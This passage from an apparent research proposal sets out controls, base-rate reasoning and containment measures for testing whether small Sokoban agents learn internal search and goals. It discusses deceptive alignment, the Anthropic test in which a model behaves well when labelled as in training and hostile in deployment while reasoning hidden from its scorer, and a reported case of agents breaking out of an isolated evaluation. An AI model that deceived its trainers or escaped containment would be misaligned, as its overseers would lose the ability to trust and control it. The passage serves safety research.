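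An agent might also fill two rings and two red squares, which would suggest that it has several goals, like the maze agent. Or it might ignore both kinds of square because it has learned to look for red rings, a goal that fits the training levels as well as either simpler one. If a network trained by prediction pushes boxes onto red squares, it may just have inferred the recorded players' goal incorrectly, so this would be weaker evidence of a mesa-objective than the same behaviour after training by reward.

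### Controls and negative results

Each test needs controls, because networks that don't plan can sometimes pass. For a heuristic-only control, researchers could write a program that pushes the nearest box towards the nearest target unless this would put it in a corner, then train networks of all four architectures to copy its moves. Unlike the program, these networks have internal activity to probe. Some of the recurrent networks should also learn a rule that passes information across the board without comparing routes, such as marking every square that connects to a target. They would need more time on larger boards, so testing them would show whether benefiting from extra time is enough to indicate planning.

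The control for each intervention is a random edit of the same size. Some of the random edits by Bush and colleagues succeeded in about 30 per cent of levels, so a 40 per cent success rate would mean little without this comparison.

The third control is a set of planted optimisers with the same inputs and outputs as the trained agents. Each should contain a known route search and a goal that the researchers can set to rings or to red. Someone outside the team could mix these networks with the heuristic-only ones and hide the labels until testing is over.

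The results would show how far to trust a test. Suppose a test detects nine out of ten planted optimisers and wrongly flags one out of ten heuristic-only networks. If 100 out of 1,000 trained networks search, the test would flag 90 of them and 90 of the 900 that don't, so half of its positive results would be wrong. If a second test had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first test's, 90 per cent of the networks flagged by both would really search. Tests that share an assumption, such as the format of the plan, won't have independent errors, which is another reason to combine several methods with different assumptions.

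A negative result from the same test would look more reassuring, since only 10 of the 820 networks that tested negative would be searchers. But that figure assumes emergent searches are as easy to detect as planted ones. They are probably harder to detect, because people tend to build a search from neat parts and nothing in training favours keeping those parts separate.

A researcher who uses the wrong methods could conclude that a model does not plan when it does. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) replicated the findings on planned rhymes in openly available language models. Methods applied to the main stream of activity between layers worked for factual recall, but all of them failed for planning. The researchers found the planning only by examining simpler features and the routes information took through attention.

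A network may also plan in one task but be too small to plan in another, as Hanna and Ameisen suggest happens in language models. The table below gives the most likely interpretation of several possible results.

| Result | Likeliest meaning |
|---|---|
| The tests miss the planted optimisers too | The methods are inadequate, and the result says little about training |
| The agent can't solve new levels | It is too small or needs more training |
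| The tests find planted searches but none in a capable agent | It probably uses heuristics, or stores its plan in an untested form |
| The agent plans, but no edit changes its goal | Its goal may be inseparable from its planning, as in the DRC |
| The agent plans only when trained on many levels | Task diversity matters, at least in Sokoban |

If well-checked tests found no planning in any of the 720 runs, this would count against the idea that varied tasks and repeated computation readily produce search at these sizes. But the result would be surprising, because DRCs of about the middle size have already learned to plan. A fault in the new set-up would therefore be a more likely explanation than a general property of networks.

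### Keeping the experiments safe

A network's parameter count is a poor measure of its danger. The largest network in this design has 5 million parameters and can only choose one of four directions on a simulated board. If it learned a goal its designers disliked, it could at worst put simulated boxes in the wrong places. A network of the same size that controlled a vehicle could injure someone. A large language model can be dangerous even when its assigned task is a board game, because it may know how to attack the computer running the game.

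Safety therefore depends on what a system can do and what it can reach. In this design, the agent would play in a closed simulation with no internet connection. It would receive only the board and, at most, its own memory from earlier in the same episode, and it could not write text or run code. Each episode would end after a fixed number of moves. The networks would start from random parameters, so they would have no knowledge of computers or people from earlier training.

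The researchers should finish testing networks of one size before they train the next size. They should stop and review the work if an agent exploits a fault in the simulator, if it affects anything outside the game, or if the tests stop finding planted optimisers as the networks grow. They should also treat any new kind of input or action as a new experiment, even if the network stays the same size. For example, adding a language model that explains the agent's moves would give the system far more knowledge and many more possible actions.

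*Model Organisms of Misalignment* recommends similar caution for language models, advising researchers to study each failure in the earliest and smallest models capable of it, increase computation in small steps, and keep the resulting models private. The Anthropic team argued that the best models of 2023 weren't capable enough to cause serious harm, and that fine-tuning them would not add much capability. That reassurance is out of date for the strongest current models, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation that was supposed to isolate them.

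The same concern applies to AI systems that help with the research. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* tests whether such systems can make findings of this kind. An AI research assistant might be much more dangerous than the Sokoban agent it studies, because it needs to write and run code. Its access would need limits even if the experiment were harmless.

### What may not appear in small networks

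The most worrying kind of mesa-optimiser deceives its trainer, which Hubinger and colleagues call *deceptive alignment*. The network learns enough about the base objective to pursue it during training, but only as a means to some other goal. To do this, the network would have to represent something about the training process and predict that its present behaviour will affect what happens to it later. A Sokoban agent that sees only the current board has no information about either. Finding no deception in any of the 720 runs would therefore be no evidence that larger systems are honest.

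Researchers could add some of the missing parts, such as a light beside the board that is on during training and off afterwards, or rewards that carry over into the next episode, as Hubinger proposes. If an agent behaved differently when the light went off, it would have learned to distinguish the two situations. But a simple rule could produce the same change without any understanding of training. The more information the researchers supplied, the closer the result would also come to a planted example.

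The Anthropic team's proposed test for language models has the same limitation. The team would instruct a model to tell users that it hates them, label each conversation as training or deployment, and reward the model for being helpful and harmless in training. They would also give it space to reason, hidden from the system that scores its answers. If the model behaved well in training and followed the hostile instruction in deployment, the test would show that this change in behaviour can survive safety training, but not that a model would develop the hostile goal by itself. However, the team planned to remove the instruction and the labels in later versions.

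Other failures depend on knowledge that small agents lack. Hubinger and colleagues describe a cleaning robot whose goal is to minimise the amount of stuff in existence, and which cleans well only because it wrongly believes that cleaning destroys dirt. Its behaviour would change when it learned that this was false. A Sokoban agent in a fixed game has little of that kind left to learn. It also can't persuade people, hide its reasoning from a reader or work with copies of itself.

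Trends across the three sizes might help researchers predict what larger networks will do, but only for behaviour that has already begun to appear. The largest of the three networks is about 17 times the size of the smallest. The Qwen-3 model that planned one word ahead had 14 billion parameters, 2,800 times as many as the largest network in this design, and had learned from text instead of a single game.
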